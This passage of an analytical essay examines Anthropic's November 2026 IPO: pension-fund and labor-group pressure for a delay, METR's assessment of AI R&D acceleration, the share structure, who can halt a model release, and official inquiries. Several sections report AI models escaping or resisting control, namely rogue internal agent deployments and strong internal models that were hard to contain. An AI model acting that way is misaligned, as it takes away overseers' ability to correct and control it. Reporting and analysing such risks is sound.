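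The dates also suggest that this step originated with Amodei's September proposal. Anthropic publicly committed to it on September 12, and a company can hardly settle the confidentiality terms and security checks for such access in one day. The letter might have influenced the timing of the announcement, but there is no evidence that it did.

Amodei's essay had set out the evaluators' tasks, but how much they can see depends on which employees' access METR's resembles. AI companies usually keep their most sensitive material, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), from most of their staff. An evaluator with an ordinary employee's access could read internal discussions and still miss some of the most important evidence.

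METR also had access to inside information at Anthropic before October. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. The report studied the risks from the companies' internal use of AI, including rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. METR expected that such deployments could become substantially more robust, and so harder to stop, within months.

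That forecast, which came from outside Anthropic, supports Levine's main safety concern, loss of control. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, so it might well have reported on Anthropic that autumn even without Levine's letter or Amodei's essay. The October arrangement could still improve on periodic reviews, because an evaluator who works on site can follow a new model during training and hear about an incident soon after it happens. A periodic reviewer relies more on what the company collects for the review.

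### What METR found in November

On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as changing a program until it passes a set of tests, have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. The estimate applies less to other kinds of work, such as deciding which research question to pursue.

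METR often measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for them. An invented example on that scale shows what a doubling of speed means. Suppose the length of the tasks used to double every six months and now doubles every three. Over one year, it grows by these factors:

Old pace: 2^(12/6) = 4

New pace: 2^(12/3) = 16

A model that could do eight hours of a person's work would reach 32 hours after a year at the old pace and 128 hours at the new one. Because this growth compounds, doubling the pace squares the yearly growth factor, from 4 to 16. A safety team that planned for the old pace would have prepared for a much weaker model.

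METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had said it did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Both statements can be true. If progress went from one unit a year to two, and AI accounted for more than half of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to between 1.5 and 2 units. More computing power or more staff could explain the rest. The August report also covered an earlier period, February through July, while METR was describing October.

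METR did not think those differences excused the report. In a separate review, also from November, it found that the August report had understated the acceleration.

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risk from automated research and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the survey's framing could affect the answers. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had worked 19% more slowly.

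METR also objected in May that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. By November, METR estimated that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

### How far METR's work met Levine's request

Levine had asked Anthropic to respond fully and transparently. METR saw the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers speed up.

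That reason is consistent with Amodei's call for a slower pace, because a published account of what makes AI research faster would help every competing developer. Withholding that information also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how much each mattered.

Investors therefore had to trust METR's reading of evidence they could not see. Shareholders similarly rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, since few look at the underlying records. But financial auditors follow published standards, answer to a regulator and can be sued for careless work, and no comparable system governed METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR did make clear how much was missing, so readers could judge how far to rely on the published part.

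METR's assessment came out two weeks before the listing, just before the roadshow was expected to start. Buyers therefore had an outside evaluation before the underwriters priced the shares, and Anthropic did not have to delay the IPO to provide it. This weakens the argument that the evaluators needed a pause to report anything useful, but doesn't refute it. METR published only three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, and a longer study might have covered more.

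METR's November assessment also dealt mainly with the pace of development. Levine had also raised safety, cyberattacks, misuse and governance, and an estimate of how fast models improve does not show whether Anthropic can keep control of them or stop criminals from using them. Anthropic had partly met Levine's request on one of his five concerns if he only wanted the company to respond openly. If he wanted it to resolve them, the assessment counted against Anthropic, because METR found that the models were improving faster than the company had reported in August.

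### SOC Investment Group's campaign

SOC Investment Group had asked Anthropic to delay its IPO about a month before Levine did. The group works with pension funds sponsored by unions in the Strategic Organizing Center, an American labor coalition. Most campaigns on its website concern workers' rights, executive pay and boards at companies such as Starbucks, Tesla and McDonald's, but its September letter to Anthropic was about safety, according to the news report *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*.

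SOC had already challenged one AI developer's IPO that year. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that SOC complained to the SEC on June 16 that SpaceX's filing did not mention that many xAI co-founders had left after the February merger. SpaceX had already listed four days earlier. SOC began its challenge to Anthropic's IPO two months before the listing.

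When Anthropic did not postpone the IPO, SOC Investment Group turned to the banks and then to the buyers. It published its letter to Goldman Sachs on October 21, a week after Levine's letter, and then wrote to JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley.

| Date in 2026 | Sender | Recipient | Request | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | SOC | Anthropic | Delay the IPO | Postpone or withdraw it |
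| October 14 | Levine | Anthropic | Pause the IPO until the company had dealt with the risks | Postpone or withdraw it |
| October 21 | SOC | Goldman Sachs | Postpone the IPO | Advise a delay or leave the offering |
| Between October 21 and November 10 | SOC | JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley | Postpone the IPO | Advise a delay or leave the offering |
| November 10 | SOC | Prospective investors | Be cautious | Buy fewer shares, offer less or stay out |

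An underwriter cannot postpone an IPO on its own, but a company would struggle to sell tens of billions of dollars of shares without large banks. Investors can also sue the banks over a misleading prospectus, though Anthropic's long account of its risks reduced that danger.

The banks had a strong financial reason to stay. Assuming their combined fee was 1% of the $81.3 billion raised, they shared about $813 million. A bank that left would have lost its share to a competitor, and the IPO would probably have gone ahead anyway. SOC needed several banks to act together, but each had reason to expect the others to stay.

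By November 10, in the week when the roadshow was expected to start, SOC Investment Group was only urging prospective investors to be cautious. This request suited the financial argument about AI risk better than a request for a delay did, because investors could follow it and still buy, by ordering fewer shares or insisting on a lower price.

Levine was in a weak position to make the same appeal, because the pension funds' own index portfolios would have to buy the shares. He could have asked the funds' active managers not to buy, but he is not known to have done so.

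Unlike SOC, the comptroller had a possible source of influence over the banks, because his office helps sell the city's bonds and large banks compete for that work. There is no sign that he used city business to pressure them over Anthropic's IPO, which would have been far more aggressive than writing to Amodei and might have led to accusations that he was abusing his office.

Levine and SOC both wanted a delay and gave safety as a reason. Levine set a vague condition that Anthropic could in principle meet. SOC lacked the backing of a public office, but it pressed for a delay for longer and wrote to three groups that could have stopped or shrunk the sale. The two shared an interest in labor relations at Starbucks and might easily have coordinated over Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that they did.

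Neither Anthropic nor the banks seem to have answered SOC publicly. The campaign did not stop the sale. The expected valuation fell between October and the pricing, but investors had other reasons to pay less, and no evidence connects the fall to SOC or Levine.

### Other pension funds

In May, Levine had appealed to SpaceX together with DiNapoli and Frost, the heads of two other large public pension systems. He wrote to Anthropic on his own in October, and no other public pension fund seems to have joined him publicly. DiNapoli and Frost are not known to have taken a position on his request.

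One likely reason is that the SpaceX letter relied on rules its signatories already agreed on. Public pension funds have campaigned for one vote per share for decades, and the Council of Institutional Investors has a written policy on it. They had no comparable policy on when an AI company is safe enough to list. Before signing the letter to Anthropic, a trustee would have had to decide how dangerous the company's models were and whether a delay would help, and AI experts disagree about both.

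Many funds also had money at stake. Besides North Carolina and the other American plans with Anthropic holdings, the company's backers included the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and CPP Investments, which invests the money behind Canada's national pension. *Anthropic files to go public* (McIntyre, 2026) said in June that they could earn large returns once the company listed. Because these funds have a duty to their own members, their trustees would have had to believe that the lower investment risk was worth more than the cost of waiting before they could support a delay.

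The other investors who stayed silent may still have agreed with Levine. Large investors often raise concerns privately, and they had unusually good opportunities to do so while Anthropic was seeking buyers. Still, his appeal would have been stronger if other funds had publicly supported it. New York City's stake was so small that Anthropic could lose the city as a willing buyer without much effect on the sale, but the price might have been affected if several large public funds had jointly refused to buy.

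### Analysts, officials and protesters

There was also little public debate over Levine's letter. 东方财富网 and JRJ quoted Levine's side and Anthropic, but no union leader, elected official or rival investor for or against the request. None of the unions with seats on the pension boards is known to have backed Levine publicly, though he might have expected their support. Anthropic's existing shareholders and supporters of faster AI development had reasons to object, but they don't seem to have done so publicly.

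Investors paid more attention to the prospectus when Anthropic published it later that month. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*, Lim (2026) reported that the filing lifted markets and drew strong interest from investors, which suggests that its frank account of the dangers did little to discourage buyers. Analysts told Lim that the disclosures could bring more scrutiny from regulators but also showed that the company was transparent. Although they were not responding to Levine, their point about transparency could also serve as a reply to his request for openness.

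The loudest opposition came too late to affect the preparations. On November 18, the day before the listing, Combs (2026) reported on a petition against the IPO in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*. The Center for AI Safety released a statement the same day calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Critics accused the company of retreating from its promises on regulation, and protest messages had appeared in front of its San Francisco headquarters. The petitioners objected mainly to the danger to people's lives, whether or not they owned any shares. Levine may have shared that fear, but as an adviser to pension funds he had to explain what an AI disaster would do to an investment.

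## The prospectus, Levine's second warning and the listing in November

Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, twelve days after Levine wrote to Amodei. Outsiders could now see how the company divided control among its founders, its employees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and ordinary shareholders. A week later Levine warned about the IPO again, with more emphasis on shareholders' rights.

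### Five classes of stock

The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Classes A and N are ordinary investments. Classes F, T and E carry votes but no claim on the company's profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
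| F (a single share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |

General matters are the questions on which shareholders as a whole vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The 50.1% figure can therefore mislead. Libnanews' *Anthropic : qui contrôle les votes après l'entrée en Bourse ?* (2026) pointed out that holders of a different class of stock choose most of the directors.

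The formula for Class F keeps the founders at 50.1% of the general vote, even if Anthropic issues a billion new Class A shares. State officials who later wrote to the company put the founders' economic stake at 10%, 东方财富网 reported. By comparison, Musk had about 79% of the votes at SpaceX with about 42% of the equity.

Levine's May letter to SpaceX, which asked for a chair who was not also the chief executive, gives a standard for judging these terms. Anthropic formally meets that request because Daniela Amodei chairs the board, but she is hardly independent of management, as she is the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic does better on the removal of the chief executive. Nobody could dismiss Musk without his own vote, but the trust's four directors are a majority of Anthropic's board and could in principle dismiss Dario Amodei.

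Anthropic does worse on time limits. Levine had wanted SpaceX's super-voting shares to end within seven years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the trust to take over only after enough of them had left.

### What a pension fund can vote on

A pension fund that owns Class A shares can vote on three directors, the choice of auditor, most mergers and other shareholders' proposals, but the founders can decide each of these alone. The main exception is a change to the company's charter that would harm Class A in particular. Delaware law generally gives the harmed class a separate vote on such a change, so the Class F share cannot outvote Class A.

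The New York City pension funds' part of the general vote will be tiny. If their index portfolios bought $104 million of shares at the IPO price, the high estimate for those purchases, they would own about 1.25 million of Anthropic's 13.22 billion shares, which together carry 49.9% of the votes:

1.25 million ÷ 13.22 billion × 49.9% ≈ 0.005%

The true figure is somewhat higher because Class N shares do not vote, so Class A shares carry more of the 49.9%. By the same method, IPO buyers together would have only a little over 4% of the vote.

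A shareholder proposal might still be useful. Levine could ask the company to report on how it decides to release models, as he asked Starbucks to restore a board committee. Shareholders normally have to own shares for at least a year before they can submit a proposal. The founders could vote Levine's proposal down, but the count would show how many other shareholders supported it.

### Who could stop a model

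None of these votes would let a shareholder stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. The prospectus is also unclear about who inside the company could. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, whether such decisions had to go to the board. Frazier did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for that.

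Suppose Amodei wants to release a model that others at Anthropic consider too dangerous. Delaware law puts the directors in charge of the company's business, so they could order him to hold it back and dismiss him if he refused. Four of the seven votes would be enough, and the trust elects four directors.

The trustees cannot stop the release themselves. If the four directors side with Amodei, the trustees can remove them and elect others, who can then stop it. Replacing directors takes time, and the trustees first have to learn of the danger. Stopping the release would also be too late if someone had already stolen the model or it was causing harm inside the company.

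Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The employees therefore matter in such a dispute even though they cannot elect a majority of the board. They know more than most trustees about what the models can do, but many own shares that would lose value if Anthropic held back a profitable product.

OpenAI's history suggests how such a dispute might go. Its board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so the case did not test whether a board could halt a dangerous model. It did show that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to keep him out when the staff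 want him back.

OpenAI has since adopted a clearer rule. Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits." Even so, the agreement shows that an AI company can say in writing who may stop a release, and Levine could have asked Anthropic to do the same.

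Anthropic's arrangement depends heavily on the trustees. The trust is designed to have five, and the founders helped choose the first ones. Frazier called this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Trustees whom the founders helped choose may share their concern for safety, but may also be slow to oppose them.

The structure gives better protection in the opposite case, when the directors want to hold back a profitable model and investors object. Public shareholders cannot replace the trust's directors, and the founders can outvote them on the other three seats. Shareholders therefore could not force the release, though a falling share price could still make it harder to raise money or keep staff.

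### Levine's warning of November 2

This protection complicates Levine's second warning. Al Bayan compiled its account of the warning from news agencies and did not quote him. Most of the account repeats the October letter, including his point that the pension funds would probably become long-term investors.

The headline adds Levine's warning that the IPO would weaken shareholders' rights. In October, reporters had disagreed on whether he meant the governance of the company or of its technology. He wrote the October letter before Anthropic published the S-1, but by November he could read the terms of the Class F share, which resembled what he had opposed at SpaceX. That probably explains the change of emphasis, although the article mentions no demand for one vote per share or for an end date on the founders' control.

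Levine's concerns about AI safety and shareholders' rights can conflict. Under one vote per share, outside investors could elect three directors who favored faster growth and opposed any costly delay to a model. Someone worried mainly about AI safety might prefer directors who can ignore the share price, which someone worried mainly about shareholders' rights would oppose. Anthropic has defended its structure as a way to protect its safety mission from short-term commercial pressure.

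The conflict is only partial, because directors can be accountable without shareholders voting on every decision. Anthropic could publish the trust's rules and reasons for choosing directors, name the people who can halt a release, and set a date on which the founders' special votes end unless other shareholders renew them. The first two steps would also help with safety. It is less clear that an end date would, because the founders might be more cautious than whoever replaced them.

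### Anthropic's warnings about its own technology

In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also warned that it might slow or stop development if it concluded that the available safeguards were inadequate for the risks of continuing, according to Al Bayan.

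That risk factor comes close to what Levine wanted to hear. Anthropic kept the option of slowing down and warned investors that doing so could cost them money, but it did not commit to slowing down.

In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access on its own but would adopt the rest of Amodei's plan for a slower pace only if the whole industry did. He also wrote that the company had made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and expected to lose to its rivals without it. In September, Amodei had given recursive self-improvement as his main reason for slowing down. Both positions follow from the belief that self-improving AI is powerful, and an agreement with competitors would reconcile them. Without an agreement, the business plan gives Anthropic a strong reason to continue.

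He thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The press tended to describe the prospectus as unusually alarming. Both views can be right, because a long list of risk factors can be mostly about chips, competitors and lawsuits.

The risk disclosures were probably not a reply to Levine, because the press had reported the draft's warnings about the models' behavior before he wrote. The public version's risk section was about 13 pages longer than the leaked draft's, but questions from the SEC or events over the summer could easily explain the difference.

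In an amended S-1 on November 10, Anthropic made a disclosure that bore directly on Levine's concern about pace. It wrote that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold is met when the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. Anthropic relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

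The amendment came five days after METR's assessment. It was a significant admission, because in August Anthropic had still rated the risk from automated research as low. But it did not require the company to pause, and the 14-day waiting period for new models came only after the listing.

### Questions from Congress and five states

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei on October 27, the day after the public filing. According to DoNews' *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (2026), she asked whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' abilities, how the money from the IPO would affect the risks, and how much of the company's revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. She set a deadline of November 3. DoNews reported at the end of October that there was no public sign of a change to the IPO's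 timetable.

Three senior House Democrats wrote to Anthropic and four other companies on the same day. They asked for all known cases in which a model had escaped control or someone had bypassed its safeguards. They also wanted companies to report new cases within 48 hours, or within 24 hours if critical infrastructure was involved. Their requests were more precise than Levine's and did not depend on whether a company was selling shares.

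Officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico followed in mid-November, according to 东方财富网. They asked Anthropic to settle three issues before trading began:

- how it would manage the existential risks it had warned of, including loss of control over its models
- how shareholders could hold its leaders to account, with a fixed end date for the founders' special rights and more information about the trust
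- how much a delayed model release would cost the company in revenue, cash and profits, which it should explain in public reports

The first two requests resemble Levine's concerns, though the officials did not ask for an open-ended pause. The third is new and would tell investors how much a safety delay could cost them. Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion would grow by 45% in the next quarter if it released a new model, but by only 20% if it held the model back. Only the starting revenue is real:

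$16.8 billion × 1.45 ≈ $24.4 billion

$16.8 billion × 1.20 ≈ $20.2 billion

The delay would cost about $4.2 billion in revenue that quarter. Publishing such estimates would help investors see whether a company could afford to be careful, and its executives would find it harder to claim later that a delay was impossible.

Laura Montoya, New Mexico's treasurer, called the requests the minimum that every AI company should meet before going public. But Anthropic was about to price its shares when the news came out, so it had almost no time to meet the requests. Warren would have more leverage in the future as chair of the Senate Banking Committee, a post that Eastmoney (东方财富网) expected her to take in January after Democrats won control of the Senate in the midterm elections.

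### The price

Expectations for Anthropic's value changed sharply over the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Late May, private funding round | – | $965 billion |
| Mid-October, when Levine wrote | – | Up to $2 trillion expected |
| November, proposed price range | $70–78 | About $1.27–1.41 trillion |
| November 18, IPO price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| December 3, closing price | $121.04 | About $2.2 trillion |

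The $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. It implies about 18 billion shares, and the estimates for the price range and for December 3 are based on the same count.

The third-quarter results gave investors a reason to pay less than they had expected to in October. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, put revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, when it had grown by about 144%. He blamed the slowdown partly on strong competition from OpenAI and on users' dislike of several Claude models. If annual sales are estimated at four times the third-quarter figure, a $2 trillion valuation would have been about 30 times sales, and a $1.5 trillion valuation about 22 times.

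Costs had also risen. The early figures included an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which would mean a profit of about $1.8 billion. In its November 2 filing, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, so both numbers can be correct.

Technology shares were volatile in the same weeks. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that investors were asking whether valuations had risen too far and too fast. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found the opening valuation "too rich for our tastes." The investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying in the IPO or just after it, because better chances often come later.

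Demand was nevertheless stronger than the underwriters had planned for. They had proposed to sell 825 million shares, which would have raised $57.8 billion to $64.4 billion at the original price range. In its pricing announcement, Anthropic (2026) increased the number to 980 million at $83 each, for the record $81.3 billion. Ruwitch (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* that the sale came despite growing fears of an AI bubble.

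The underwriters used their option to buy all 147 million extra shares from Anthropic at the IPO price, which brought the IPO to $93.5 billion, according to the closing announcement from Anthropic (2026). Underwriters usually have such an option and tend to use all of it only when the shares trade above the IPO price. Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders received the rest. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reported that SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, or $85.7 billion including its extra shares.

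Seven technology companies also bought $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares at the same price. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chip maker TSMC. Several of them supply Anthropic's chips or computing power, so some of their money may return to them as payment. Warren had asked about such ties three weeks earlier.

### Whether the letter affected the IPO

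The letter did not visibly delay the IPO. A company that files confidentially must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before the roadshow. Anthropic published its statement on October 26, so the roadshow could start on November 10, in the week investors had expected before Levine wrote.

Anthropic then took 23 days to go from public filing to pricing. The median was 27.5 days for 22 large US companies that went public between 2019 and 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. FutureSearch had expected pricing between November 20 and 24, partly because Fortune had reported plans for a debut in Thanksgiving week, but Anthropic was ready before then. Anthropic had moved the listing from October to November before Levine wrote, so that delay cannot have been a response to him either.

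An effect on the price is harder to rule out. The valuation fell by a quarter between the letter and the IPO, though slower growth, higher costs and a weak market for technology shares are enough to explain the fall. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's value on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by only about 4% on the third-quarter revenue news. That news came in the same week as Levine's letter, so the letter is unlikely to have had a large separate effect.

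The rebound is stronger evidence that Levine's concerns were not the main reason for the lower price. By December 3, the shares had risen 46% above the IPO price and the company was worth more than the $2 trillion expected in October, even though Anthropic had not resolved those concerns. Some buyers may have stayed away because of the risks he described, but demand from other buyers more than made up for their absence.

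Mowshowitz calculated from the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion on hand, so delaying the IPO by a few months would not have left it short of cash. It had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, far more than it held even after the IPO, so it would eventually need a great deal of outside money. That need was not urgent in November, and Anthropic went ahead then more by choice than necessity.

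A delay would not obviously have harmed the New York City pension funds, and the listing did not immediately make them large shareholders. Their portfolios that track the Russell indexes did not need to buy shares until Anthropic joined those indexes in mid-December. The funds' active managers did not need Levine's approval to order shares in the IPO or to buy them from November 19 onward, but it is not clear whether any did.

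### The November statement and the doubts of staff

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, released its statement against Anthropic on the day the underwriters set the IPO price. The statement's organizers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also cited its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Both criticisms repeated Levine's complaint about consistency in harsher terms, and the S-1 had given critics new material for the accusation about self-improving AI.

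The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. A group this mixed could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings without agreeing on what the company should do instead. *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The statement was a judgment of the company and contained little new evidence about its models, so an investor who had read the S-1 would have learned little from it.

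Axios reported the same day that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

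OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back. Anthropic is right about one important risk, because a model used for research can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. That risk also complicates the question of who can halt a model, because a rule about releases would not cover a model that Anthropic used only for its own work.

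Axios published its report five days after trading began. Levine's main concern had been loss of control, and employees who work with the models can judge that danger better than a comptroller can. But Axios described the views of unnamed people, and "many" could mean dozens or hundreds in companies with thousands of employees. The report supports Levine's view that the problem was unsolved when Anthropic sold its shares, but it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, which he needed for his argument about the share price.

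It may also matter legally, because US courts have let investors sue companies that described a problem as merely possible when it had already happened. If Anthropic knew before the IPO that it could not reliably control a particular model, its lawyers would have to show that the prospectus had covered this adequately. Nothing in Axios' account shows that the prospectus was inadequate, since the company had warned at length about models that resist control.

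The doubts could also affect the balance of power inside Anthropic, because the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust. If many employees are afraid of the strongest models, they may refuse that support in a dispute over safety, and the trust would then have more power than the voting rules alone give it.

### An appeal to the index providers

Levine tried again in December, this time by appealing to the companies that run stock indexes. Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic's index entry* (2026) reported that financial officials from five Democratic-run states wrote to Nasdaq and FTSE Russell on December 7, asking both to put off adding Anthropic to their indexes. Levine signed only the letter to FTSE Russell, probably because the pension funds follow its Russell indexes.

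The officials pointed to the volatile trading in SpaceX after index providers added it quickly. They wrote that fast entry "can require index-tracking funds to purchase highly volatile, insufficiently seasoned securities." Insufficiently seasoned securities are those that have not traded long enough for investors to judge them. Among other things, the officials wanted the market to have time to absorb the shares that insiders would be free to sell.

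The dates partly support that argument. FTSE Russell planned to add Anthropic after the close of trading on December 11, so index portfolios would buy two trading days before the first limits on selling ended. By January 5, existing shareholders could be free to sell a number of shares equal to more than half of those bought in the IPO. If the price fell as those shares came onto the market, portfolios that had waited until mid-January would pay less.

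Waiting could also mean paying more. It had already been expensive, since an index portfolio able to buy at $83 in November would have done much better than one that bought at the early December price. The officials could not know which way the price would move next. Their better argument was that with more shares available, a rush of buying by index funds would affect the price less.

Unlike the October letter, this one asked for a specific step, and its recipient could take that step without settling any question about AI safety. It arrived only four days before the planned entry. FTSE Russell's owner, Nasdaq and Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters.
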